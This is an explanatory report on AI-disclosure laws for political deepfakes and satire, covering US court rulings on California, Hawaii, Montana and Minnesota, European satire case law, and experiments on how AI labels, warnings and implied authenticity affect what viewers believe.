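From February of each election year until the general election, Hawaii's Act 191 prohibited people from recklessly distributing realistic manipulated advertisements about candidates or ballot issues if these risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. Such material was lawful if it carried a disclaimer stating that the media was manipulated and showed something that did not occur. On a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as any others. Anyone who had edited existing footage also had to cite the original. The act did not single out satire. The Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident sued.

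Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191 on 30 January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces much of the order. Park found that the law reached well beyond fraud and defamation because it punished the mere risk of harm, and that Hawaii had not shown that milder measures would fail. The state settled in May 2026 and agreed to pay more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a page by Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented the satirists.

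Objections to compulsory notices now come from a campaign committee as well as comedians. Montana requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements that contain AI-generated material, and a federal judge found the law likely unconstitutional in September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that the state had accused the committee of breaking the law. The ruling protects the committee and a former legislator for this election, according to Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026).

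Minnesota's law is still in force. It makes it a crime to knowingly share a deceptive deepfake in the 90 days before an election with the aim of influencing voters, and it has no explicit exemption for labelled deepfakes. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked for an order suspending the law while their case continued. The trial judge refused, partly because Franson had waited too long and partly because Kohls already labelled the videos as parody, so the law did not appear to threaten them. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in February 2026 (MLex, *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal*, 2026). Its decision concerned emergency relief and did not declare the law constitutional.

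Musk's company X also sued Minnesota. The judge put its constitutional claims on hold until the Kohls appeal ends (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). X's remaining claim failed because the company could not show that it had ever spread deepfakes to influence an election (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). Minnesota's law, the strictest of these election laws, has survived longest, mainly because no court has yet ruled on its substance.

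These cases leave American satirists with different rules in each state. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, a September 2026 overview, the lawyer Shapanka found no federal rules on AI in elections and no emerging consensus among the states.

### Why a required notice counts as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a speaker's choice of what to leave out as well as what to say. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past collections had reached charity. The figures were true, but the state was still deciding what the fundraisers had to say. Satirists make the same objection to AI notices, because even an accurate notice puts the government's words into their work against their wishes.

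Once a court accepts that a notice is compelled speech, it usually applies strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that it has a compelling interest and that its rule is the least restrictive way to serve it. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest. He agreed that political deepfakes endanger elections and mentioned the 2024 robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the polls. But the state failed to show that its rule was the least restrictive way to address that danger.

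California had asked for the less strict test that courts apply to campaign-funding disclosure rules. Mendez replied that satirists work in an explicitly creative context and that even a pure transparency rule gets strict scrutiny when it applies to non-commercial speech. His reasoning covers every compulsory notice on a non-commercial work, whatever its wording, so a tiny "AI" in the corner of the umbrella clip would face the same test as a banner across the mayor's face.

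A state could still pass the test, but it would need much better evidence than California and Hawaii produced. Both judges asked whether other measures could work instead, and pointed to fact-checking, public education and existing defamation laws. Experts for both states said deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up. The satirists' experts pointed to Community Notes, the system through which X users add context to posts. The judges found that the states, which had the burden of proof, had not shown such corrections to be inadequate, but neither judge found that corrections work well.

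That is a reasonable way to decide a free-speech case but a weak guide to policy. A Community Note is a harm label that other people attach, and some viewers will have seen the post before the note appears. A defamation suit takes even longer, and only the person whose reputation suffered can bring it. Judges prefer these remedies because they leave the joke alone, but the remedies would not help the first viewers of the umbrella clip.

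States have more freedom to require disclosures in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a state can require factual and uncontroversial information in commercial advertising as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. New York's rule on synthetic performers is therefore much easier to defend than California's rule on parody. Laws aimed at AI companies have also fared better in court. A trial court refused to block a California law that requires the companies to disclose what they train their models on, and xAI's appeal was pending in 2026, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

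### Does a label kill the joke?

In 2016 Anthony Novak of Parma, Ohio, set up a Facebook page that copied the local police department's. One post advertised police jobs and "strongly" encouraged minorities not to apply. Police arrested Novak, and he spent four days in jail before a jury acquitted him. He sued the city, but a federal appeals court ruled that the officers had legal immunity. In October 2022 The Onion, a satirical newspaper, filed a brief in *Novak v. City of Parma* urging the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Court declined in February 2023.

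The Onion's brief was partly a parody of a legal filing, and claimed a daily readership of 4.3 trillion. Its serious argument was that parody depends on the double-take The Babylon Bee describes, when readers see how easily they accepted the pompous official voice, and that a notice beforehand would prevent them from making that mistake. The brief also argued that the law should ask what a reasonable reader would understand, and that such a reader does not need a disclaimer.

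Novak's case weakens that last claim a little, because he deleted comments pointing out that the page was fake. A reasonable reader could still have worked this out from the posts. The Onion's standard also conflicts with the European Commission's approach, which takes account of viewers who are easier to fool.

Mendez accepted the argument in 2025 and wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". The disclaimer at issue contained the word "satire" or "parody" in letters as large as any others on screen, so it announced the genre. His sentence, read literally, covers any label on satire, but an AI-origin label indicates only that software made the picture, and viewers can still discover the joke. Genuine announcements, such as the mayor's dubbed tax speech, could carry the same label. The objection should weaken as labelling of ordinary content spreads, because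 the label will reveal less about any particular clip. For now, an "AI" icon on a realistic clip of a mayor would still make many viewers suspicious.

The timing of a genre label matters too, as it did with the closing card. A label at the start is the worst for the satirist but probably the most useful to a stranger. A later section describes experiments on satire labels that give evidence on the size of this trade-off.

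American lawyers often cite *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) in these arguments, although it was not about labels. Hustler had printed a fake liquor advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described his first sexual experience as being with his mother in an outhouse. Falwell sued, and a jury awarded him damages for emotional distress, although it found that nobody could reasonably take the piece as fact. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that public figures cannot recover damages for emotional distress caused by a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact made knowingly or recklessly. In 2024 Mendez quoted the Court's remark that satirical cartoons have "played a prominent role in public and political debate".

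*Hustler v. Falwell* helps satirists less than they suggest when the fake is convincing. Falwell lost because the parody was unbelievable, whereas people mistook some of the AI videos in *Kohls v. Bonta* for real. The Hustler page also had small print at the bottom telling readers that it was a parody and not to take it seriously. Hustler chose to include that notice, so it has no bearing on whether the law can compel one, but it does show that ferocious satire can carry a small disclaimer.

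### Why careful speakers give up

A vague law does the most damage to people who try to obey it. A cautious comedian who cannot tell whether the law covers a sketch may drop the sketch, while someone determined to deceive ignores the law. Both judges found their state's law unconstitutionally vague because of the part that depended on harm.

Mendez gave the example of a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might please some voters and put off others, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm the candidate. At the hearing, California's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris parody that had prompted it. In Hawaii, Park objected that speakers had to judge for themselves whether their content risked changing votes, and that officials could then judge that risk differently depending on whom they supported. California's law added to the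 risk for speakers by letting almost any viewer sue, so even a comedian whose video was lawful could have to pay a lawyer to defend it.

This argument mostly applies to badly drafted laws. Lawmakers can avoid it by basing the duty on how content was made and whether it realistically shows someone doing something they never did, without mentioning electoral harm. They can also limit who may bring a case. The complaint that California favoured certain viewpoints, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate and ignored fakes that flattered one, is also mostly about drafting. Montana's requirement for negative advertisements has the same weakness.

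But a law that treats satire specially becomes vague again, because it has to define satire, and the comedian then has to guess whether the umbrella clip fits the definition. The EU's test of whether a work is "evidently" satirical has this problem, even though it is meant to help satirists. A rule that every realistic AI video of a real person must carry the same small notice would be easier to follow, although it would put the notice on more jokes. Satirists who complain about vagueness and also want an exemption are therefore asking for two things that are hard to combine.

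### What supporters of labels reply

The simplest reply is that a notice burdens speech less than a ban, since a comedian who adds a line of text can still publish the whole work. Gryboski, a reporter for the Christian Post, quotes a columnist named de Gracia, who wrote after the Hawaii ruling that The Babylon Bee "won't be seriously inconvenienced" by labels on fake images and that a responsible comedian should want them. The Babylon Bee disagrees and refuses to publish with a label, but its refusal does not show that audiences would no longer find labelled jokes funny.

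The states' laws were hard to defend partly because they were bans that speakers could avoid by adding a label. California and Hawaii prohibited the material, threatened speakers with lawsuits or penalties, and offered an exemption for a disclaimer that was sometimes too large to use. The judges could fairly treat these laws as censorship. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the Hawaii decision as a rebuff to an overly broad response, a criticism that concerns breadth more than labels. A law that only required a short notice, with a modest fine for leaving it out, would be easier to defend. That may still not be enough, because Montana's law was apparently closer to this model and lost its first round in court.

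Supporters also argue that audiences have rights. Voters want to know whether a candidate really said something, and a convincing fake deprives them of that knowledge without their agreement. The satirists' own lawsuit supports this point, because to challenge California's law they had to show that it covered them, and their evidence was that ordinary people had mistaken their videos for authentic ones. It is hard to argue this while also claiming that a reasonable person always gets the joke. The Babylon Bee could honestly answer that satire is worth confusing a few viewers, but that would concede that some people are harmed.

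A related reply compares deepfakes with impersonation. It is already illegal to pose as a government official in many circumstances, and to exploit a person's likeness without permission. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, made this comparison in support of California but admitted that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly". Mendez suggested that a narrower law might target only false statements about when, where and how to vote, but even that area is contested. In August 2026 an appeals court sided with a Minnesota group that discourages felons who are not in prison from voting, despite the state's efforts to restrict election disinformation (Cox, 2026, *Appeals Court gives Minnesota group leeway to discourage voting by nonincarcerated felons*).

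### How European human-rights law weighs satire

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression, but it also lists reasons for limiting it, including "the reputation or rights of others". The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg asks whether a restriction was necessary and proportionate, and in cases about reputation it weighs the speaker's freedom against the target's right to private life. European law has no presumption against compelled notices comparable to the American one.

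Satire still does well at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), an artists' association exhibited a painting of public figures in sexual poses, with heads cut from newspaper photographs on painted bodies. Austrian courts banned further exhibition at the request of a politician shown in it. The Strasbourg court held, by four votes to three, that the ban violated Article 10, because the painting was not meant to show reality and satire naturally exaggerates and provokes. In *Nikowitz and Verlagsgruppe News v. Austria* (2007), a magazine invented a remark by a ski champion delighting in a rival's broken leg. The Austrian courts thought a hasty reader might miss the irony, but the Strasbourg court thought the satire was clear enough and sided with the magazine.

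Even small penalties can violate freedom of expression. *Eon v. France* (2013) concerned a man who waved a placard at President Nicolas Sarkozy bearing a rude phrase that Sarkozy had famously used. He received a suspended fine of €30, and the European Court of Human Rights still found a violation, partly because the penalty could discourage other satirists. By that standard, a fine of up to €6,000 for misjudging whether a joke was "evident" needs a good justification.

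Both Austrian works were recognisable as inventions, and the court relied on that. The umbrella clip is recognisable as an invention on the comedy account, but much less so once the stranger has reposted it. These cases also dealt with punishing or banning a work, whereas a label leaves the work in place. The Strasbourg court does not appear to have ruled on mandatory AI labels. It would probably accept a small label on a realistic clip of a politician as proportionate, because the label protects the politician and the audience while burdening the comedian only slightly, but it would probably reject a banner that fills the frame.

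### A notice that might survive in America

An American state that wanted a notice on the umbrella clip while the mayor was running for re-election could avoid most of the problems that defeated California's law in court. It could require the notice on any realistic AI depiction of a real candidate, whether flattering or hostile and whoever posted it. It could keep the notice short, allow it to sit in a corner, and give strangers no right to sue.

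The state should also think hard before writing a separate rule for satire. Mendez objected that a label only for jokes would leave serious deception unlabelled. The European model avoids this problem by requiring a more prominent notice on ordinary deepfakes than on satirical ones. An American court would still demand a strong reason for treating speakers differently according to what they say. One small notice for everyone is easier to defend, though it might be too discreet to help people recognise a serious fake.

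The remaining objections are that the notice is compelled and may spoil the joke. A corner icon would have had a fair chance of being upheld under Mendez's 2024 reasoning, but its chances are poor under the 2025 opinion. The Babylon Bee's lawsuit against New Mexico could clarify the issue, because that state's notice refers to AI and not to satire. But New Mexico also requires the notice to stay on screen for the whole video, so a judge could rule against the duration without deciding whether a discreet AI-origin label is acceptable.

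## What AI labels do to belief in true and false claims

The American court cases were about whether a state may require a notice, and they produced little evidence on how a notice affects viewers. Labelling laws are based on the assumption that viewers will judge a clip more accurately if they know AI made it. Researchers have tested this assumption since 2023, mostly with news posts, and have found weaker effects than lawmakers seem to expect.

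Viewers tend to take an AI-origin label as a sign that the content is probably untrue, though it only describes how the content was made. When some posts are labeled, those without a label seem slightly more genuine, an effect called implied authenticity. Both inferences are reasonable shortcuts, since people do use AI to fake news pictures, but they fail in predictable cases. An accurate label on the mayor's dubbed tax announcement would lead some viewers to doubt a real tax. A real photograph with a false caption needs no AI label, and could seem more credible without one.

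### Labels on images that were all misleading

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in October and December 2023, with 7,579 Americans in total. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. The post had either no label or a small banner below the image. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claims.

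Every label lowered belief. The table expresses each change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Label | Kind of notice | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | AI-origin label | −0.14 |
| "False" | Harm label | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | Between the two | −0.27 |
| AI-generated and could mislead people | Combined label | −0.34 |

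The combined label had the largest effect, but it was tested in the second experiment and the others in the first, so the comparison is inexact. The gap between "AI-Generated" and "False" could be due to chance. There was no sign that mentioning AI and warning about misleading content strengthened each other's effect.

Participants also rated how much each label helped them tell whether the content was true. In the first experiment, they found "AI-Generated" less helpful than the other labels. In the second, they found it more helpful than a label warning that the image could mislead people, although "AI-Generated" contains no information about truth. This suggests that many people treat AI origin as evidence of falsehood.

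The "AI-Generated" label lowered people's stated willingness to share the post by only 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and either result could be chance. The three labels in the first experiment that did not mention AI all reduced willingness to share. People also share posts for reasons other than believing them, such as amusement, so they may share a post they doubt. The label's small effect on sharing would suit the comedian, who wants people to share the umbrella clip without believing in the tax, but it is a weakness when the clip is a deliberate fake.

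Participants only reported what they would do, so their real behaviour may differ. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content under EU law, cites newer research in which engagement fell for labelled content. If that finding holds, creators have a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

The main limitation of these experiments is that every image was misleading, so disbelief was always the right response. A label that made people doubt everything would have looked like a complete success. Testing whether labels improve judgement requires true posts as well.

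### Adding true claims and real photographs

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, ran that test in April 2025 with 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the EU. Each participant saw the same 24 posts, which looked like news items on social media, and answered a yes-or-no question about the claim in each. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half the claims in each group were true.

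The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The control group saw no labels. The second group saw "AI-Generated" in the top right corner of every AI image. The third group saw the same labels, but the labeling was wrong for two posts in each set of six, so some real photographs had a label and some AI images had none.

If labels made people think harder, they should have judged both true and false claims more accurately. If people treated the label as a verdict, they would reject labelled claims whether or not they were true. The results mostly fit the second explanation:

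| Post | Example of the claim | Belief when labels were in use | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham | Fell | Better |
| AI image, true claim | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | Fell | Worse |
| Human-made image, false claim | A new animal species is taking over at Chernobyl | Rose | Worse |
| Human-made image, true claim | Eastern quolls, an Australian marsupial, glow under ultraviolet light | No clear change | None |

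The labels helped only a little. Participants correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time when it did not. They may have done well even without labels because the researchers had asked them to look for false posts. People scrolling through a feed for fun are less alert, so a label might help them more, or they might not notice it.

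The results for true claims with AI images need some caution. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough real posts that paired the two, so they rewrote the captions of false posts with AI images to make them true. Few news organisations illustrate true stories with realistic AI images, so participants may have found the combination odd. The finding could weaken if the practice becomes normal.

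People also relied on labels that were sometimes wrong. The group that saw labelling mistakes separated true claims from false ones about as well as the group with correct labels, but it rejected fewer of the false claims that came with AI images. When the researchers asked afterwards, 67% of the group with correct labels thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there had been none. The question may have prompted this answer, but the result suggests that people can distrust a labelling system and still use it.

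### Did anyone get better at telling true from false?

Accuracy on false claims can rise simply because people have become more suspicious. To separate suspicion from discernment, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. It uses each person's hit rate H, the share of true claims they believe, and false alarm rate FA, the share of false claims they believe.

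The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 16% becomes −1. Two measures follow:

- Sensitivity, d' = z(H) − z(FA), measures how well someone tells true claims from false ones. It is zero for a person who believes both equally often.
- Response bias, c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2, measures which way someone leans. A positive value means a tendency to disbelieve, and a negative value means a tendency to believe.

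Suppose Ana reads 100 true posts and 100 false ones, and believes 69 of the true ones and 31 of the false ones. Since z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5, her sensitivity is 1.0 and her bias is 0. She then becomes warier of everything and believes only 50 of the true posts and 16 of the false ones. Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1, her sensitivity is still 1.0, but her bias has risen to 0.5.

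Ana now rejects 84 false posts instead of 69, but she also rejects 19 true posts that she used to believe, so her total number of correct answers has fallen from 138 to 134. An experiment that showed her only false posts would have measured only the improvement.

In the 2025 experiment, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Average sensitivity was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the two groups that saw labels. The researchers put the difference at 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter of what is conventionally considered a small effect. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046, with a cut-off of 0.05).

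Participants leaned towards disbelief, with an average bias of 0.47. At that bias, the sensitivity of 0.47 without labels means believing about 41 of every 100 true claims and 24 of every 100 false ones. The sensitivity of 0.41 with labels means believing about 40 and 25, or roughly one more mistake per 100 claims of each kind.

Bias did not differ clearly between the groups with and without labels, probably because labels made people more doubtful of labelled images and more trusting of the rest, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The experiment gives good reason to think labels did not improve discernment overall, but only weak evidence that they harmed it.

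Nevertheless, about 76% of participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms. This is a reason to respect the public's wish to know how content was made, but labels may give people less protection than they expect.

### How posts without a label gain credibility

Researchers first saw the effect of missing labels in studies of fact-checking. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues published experiments in which some false headlines carried warnings. The warnings lowered belief in the flagged headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, but belief in headlines without warnings rose by 0.011. Readers seemed to assume that an unflagged headline had passed a check, which the paper called the "implied truth effect". In a second experiment with more prominent warnings, both effects grew, and the rise in belief in unflagged headlines was still about a third the size of the drop for flagged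 ones.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether AI labels do the same. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. One group's label read "AI-generated", and the other's read "Misleading" with a line saying the post contained AI-generated media. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really taken place.

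Labeling an image "AI-generated" lowered its perceived authenticity by 0.27 standard deviations, and labeling it "Misleading" lowered it by 0.28. The two labels may have had similar effects because both mentioned AI. When other images were labeled, unlabeled images gained 0.057 standard deviations in perceived authenticity, about a fifth of the direct effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered perceived authenticity by about 0.09, and labels on other images raised it by about 0.02.

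Belief rose most clearly for real photographs, by 0.024. This was not a problem, because it made people slightly more likely to believe in events that had happened. For AI images without a label, the rise was 0.011 and could be chance. The experiment was too small to settle whether the two rises differ. But Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that even a small rise could matter on platforms where many AI images go unlabelled, a problem that a later section covers.

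In both 2025 experiments, people trusted human-made images more when AI images nearby had labels. In the German experiment, the human-made images showed real events, so trusting them was correct. In the other, half of the human-made images had false captions, and people believed more of those captions when the AI images were labeled. They took the fact that a picture came from a camera as proof that its caption was true.

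Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms teach users that an AI label shows where content came from, not whether it is true. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that the implied truth effect survives when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. Teaching users what labels mean is cheap and worth trying, but there is little reason to expect it to remove the effect.

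### Headlines and articles

Results for text are similar but less consistent. Altay and Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, ran two experiments on news headlines with nearly 2,000 people. According to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*, people found labelled headlines less credible and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a human. Readers assumed that AI had written the whole article. A bare label does not distinguish AI-assisted articles from AI-written ones, which matters for anyone who used AI for only a small part of a work. Altay and Gilardi did not find that unlabelled headlines gained credibility, so implied authenticity may be weaker for text than for pictures.

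Most of these experiments recruited people who had signed up to take online surveys, and who may differ from the public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) instead surveyed 3,861 British adults from a panel that recruits people at random from postal addresses. In mid-2024, participants read an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Half saw a notice at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article.

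The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced people's interest in learning more, but did not measurably change their support for basic income or their general worry about misinformation. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, likewise found that labels did not make policy messages less persuasive to Americans.

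Wang and colleagues also told half of their participants beforehand what generative AI is and that news media had begun using it. They expected this to make people more suspicious of the label, but the penalty shrank. Part of the doubt may therefore come from unfamiliarity. If so, the penalty measured in 2024 could be smaller now that far more people use AI, but nobody has repeated the experiment to check.

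Not every experiment found a penalty. Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, found no significant effect of labels on written misinformation. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showed 433 people in China short science posts in the style of the social network Weibo, some with a red notice that the content was AI-generated. The notice made true posts less credible and false posts more credible.

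Lin and Zhang suggest that Chinese readers see computers as objective, so the label makes a confident false claim sound more factual. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the same readers trusted true posts less. For that they need a second explanation, that people also see AI as cold and poor at explaining. The design may also have contributed, because the researchers deliberately chose false posts that readers in a pretest already found unconvincing, which left little room for a label to lower belief further. They also used only eight posts. This is one experiment on written health advice, but it is a good reason not to assume that a label has the same effect in every country.

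### Warnings that do not identify the fake

Some notices warn that AI content is present without showing where it is. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested a warning of this kind on 1,093 people in Britain, using clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group watched five real clips, and another watched four of those clips and a deepfake. About a third of each group reported something out of the ordinary, so the deepfake went largely unnoticed.

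A third group saw the same set with the deepfake and learned beforehand that at least one video was fake. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake alone, and nearly half chose more than one video. Deepfakes have improved greatly since 2023, so they are probably harder to spot by eye now. Lewis and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a general warning about deepfakes, which doesn't tell people which videos to doubt, made them doubt both the real and the fake videos that followed.

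This affects how well the EU's lighter disclosure works. A notice on a cinema ticket or in the credits is a general warning that AI was used, and does not show which scenes involved it. This hardly matters in a feature film, where people know the plot is invented. It matters more for The Babylon Bee's mock advertisement, which put a real picture of a judge next to an AI-generated video of him. A label beside the player would not show viewers which of the two was real. If they reacted like the participants in the Tom Cruise experiment, some would doubt the real picture too.

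### What changes when the work is fiction or satire

None of these experiments tested labels on fiction or satire. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that much AI content is entertainment that is unlikely to deceive, and they call for research on how labels affect it. The conclusions below are therefore inferred from news posts, some less directly than others.

To strangers, the umbrella clip is a false claim with an AI-made picture, which is the case that researchers have tested most. The safest inference is that an AI-origin label would make a few more of them doubt the tax. If the clip also mocks a parking charge that the mayor really did introduce, the label could lead some viewers to conclude that the charge is invented too. The drop in belief for true claims with AI images makes this plausible, but nobody has tested it on satire.

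Labeling a detective film as AI-generated should have almost no effect on belief, because viewers don't believe the events happened in the first place. Any harm the label does to the film comes from what people think of AI art, which is a separate question.

Labelling all creative work would also affect other content. Suppose a feed contains 100 labelled posts, of which 60 are deceptive. A viewer who takes the label as a sign of deception will usually be right. If the law also requires labels on 300 fantasy clips, comic songs and game scenes, only 60 of the 400 labelled posts are deceptive, and the same viewer will usually be wrong. Viewers who notice this will probably stop treating the label as a warning. True posts with AI images would then be judged more fairly, but viewers would lose much of the label's protection against fakes.

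There is indirect evidence for this kind of learning. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which people read identical Airbnb host profiles. Being told that AI had written a profile lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. Labels may therefore have less effect if they appear on everything. On the other hand, people in the 2025 experiment kept relying on labels even when a third of the labels were wrong, although they saw only 24 posts. Nobody has followed viewers over months as labelled fiction became common, so how fast they would adjust is unknown.

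Exempting creative work changes what people can infer from a missing label, because an exempt satirical clip looks the same to viewers as an AI fake that should have been labeled. The closest thing to a test of this is a 2025 experiment in which people who saw AI images with some labels missing rejected fewer false claims with AI images than people who saw every label.

The German figures allow a rough comparison of the two harms from leaving the umbrella clip unlabelled. Strangers lose the label's direct effect, worth about 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1. Implied authenticity, the credibility the clip gains from appearing among labelled posts, adds at most about 0.02. The harm in exempting a convincing satirical clip therefore comes mainly from the missing warning. These figures are for political news images, so they show only which harm is likely to be larger.

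An exemption could also make viewers less sure of real footage. If people learn that some realistic videos without labels are AI-made jokes, they will be less likely to take a missing label as a sign of authenticity. That would help them doubt fakes, but it could also make them less likely to trust journalists' real footage. If they do not learn this, they will keep trusting convincing satire as if it were real.

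The EU's rules exempt some AI content, such as images of dragons and flying sphinxes, from visible labels. These images are unlikely to deceive anyone, but leaving them unlabelled may still affect trust in labels. Before their experiment, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people, and a few said they would lose trust in a labelling system faster if obviously AI-made images had no label. They would see a missing label on a dragon as a failure, even though EU law does not require one. One participant did not care about labels on images of a dog, a pie or a car but wanted them on images of politicians and global events. Most of the group came to prefer labels on all AI images, largely because they could not agree on where to draw the line. This is an argument for full coverage, but the group was small and unusually tech-minded.

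Some evidence supports lighter disclosure. The banner that Wittenberg and colleagues used was small and sat below the picture, much like the label that the European Commission's Code allows beside a satirical video. It still lowered belief, although some participants said they had not noticed it at first. But when the stranger reposts the umbrella clip without the label, the copy could seem more authentic in a feed where other AI clips are labeled than it would if no labels existed. This effect is small, and the evidence for it is weaker for AI images than for real photographs.

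Labels on AI clips could also make a hoax that uses no AI more believable. If an impressionist filmed the umbrella speech, the video would need no AI-origin label, and people might be more likely to believe it if someone reposted it as news. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labeling AI images increased belief in false claims with human-made images, so this inference is closer to what they tested than most of the inferences about satire. Neither exempting creative work from disclosure duties nor including it would address this problem.

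Marking real footage might help with both problems. In the second of the 2020 fact-checking experiments, adding a "Verified" label to some headlines removed the extra belief in unlabelled ones. YouTube has begun to display "Captured with a camera" on some videos whose signed metadata confirms it. If enough real footage carried such a notice, people would have less reason to assume that an unlabelled clip was real, and it would matter less whether comedians labelled all their jokes. But the notice would be just as accurate on the impressionist's video, so it would have to be clear that it covers how the footage was made, not whether the mayor's tax exists.

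## Why disclosed fakes and fiction still influence people

On average, an AI-origin label lowers belief in a false post only a little, partly because some people miss it. But the umbrella clip may still do harm even when a viewer notices the label, trusts it and concludes that the mayor never gave the speech. Psychologists knew long before deepfakes existed that people often keep using information after learning that it is false, an effect called continued influence. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, note that this happens even when people remember the correction well. Explaining the effect to people beforehand weakened it but did not remove it.

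### A fake confession in a bar

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether a deepfake still influences people who learn beforehand that it is fake. Their first two experiments used a one-minute video in which John Carter, an invented local government official, admits to taking a bribe while someone secretly films him in a bar. They filmed a real version with an actor and made the deepfake by swapping in another actor's face. In a control version, slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

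Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with a short explanation of the term. Afterwards, all participants rated whether Carter was guilty, on a scale with "impossible to say" in the middle, and explained their answer in their own words.

The first experiment, with 175 Americans, compared the deepfake plus warning with the control video. Of those who saw the deepfake, 53.3% thought Carter was guilty and cited the video as a reason, compared with 12.0% of the control group. The second, with 275 Americans, used both the real video and the deepfake, each shown with either no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or the specific warning. The third, with 223 people in Britain, used a deepfake that AI software generated from scratch, in which Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer, confesses to eating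 meat.

The table shows how many people in the second and third experiments judged the person guilty because of the video:

| Video | No warning | General reminder | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Meat-eating, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Meat-eating, real | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

In the second experiment's control group, 10.4% judged Carter guilty. The deepfake raised the figure by 76 percentage points without a warning and by 37 with one, so the warning removed about half of its influence. The groups were small. The 47.1% who judged him guilty despite the warning were 16 people out of 34, so the true figure could be from about 31% to 63%. But the other two experiments gave similar results.

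Disbelieving the warning does not explain all of this. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the deepfake agreed that it was fake, and 53.8% of them still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. The figure was 44.7% in the second experiment, combining people who had read either kind of warning, and 50.0% in the third. Some of these people may have had good reason to give the confession some weight, because Clark and Lewandowsky counted anyone who answered "maybe", "probably" or "definitely" as believing the warning, including people who only leaned towards thinking the video was fake.

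When the researchers wrongly flagged the real bribe video as a deepfake, the share of participants who judged Carter guilty because of it fell by 24 percentage points. In the third experiment the drop was much smaller, and the difference in average guilt ratings could be due to chance. A false label can therefore weaken genuine evidence, which would help a politician who wants to dismiss an embarrassing recording.

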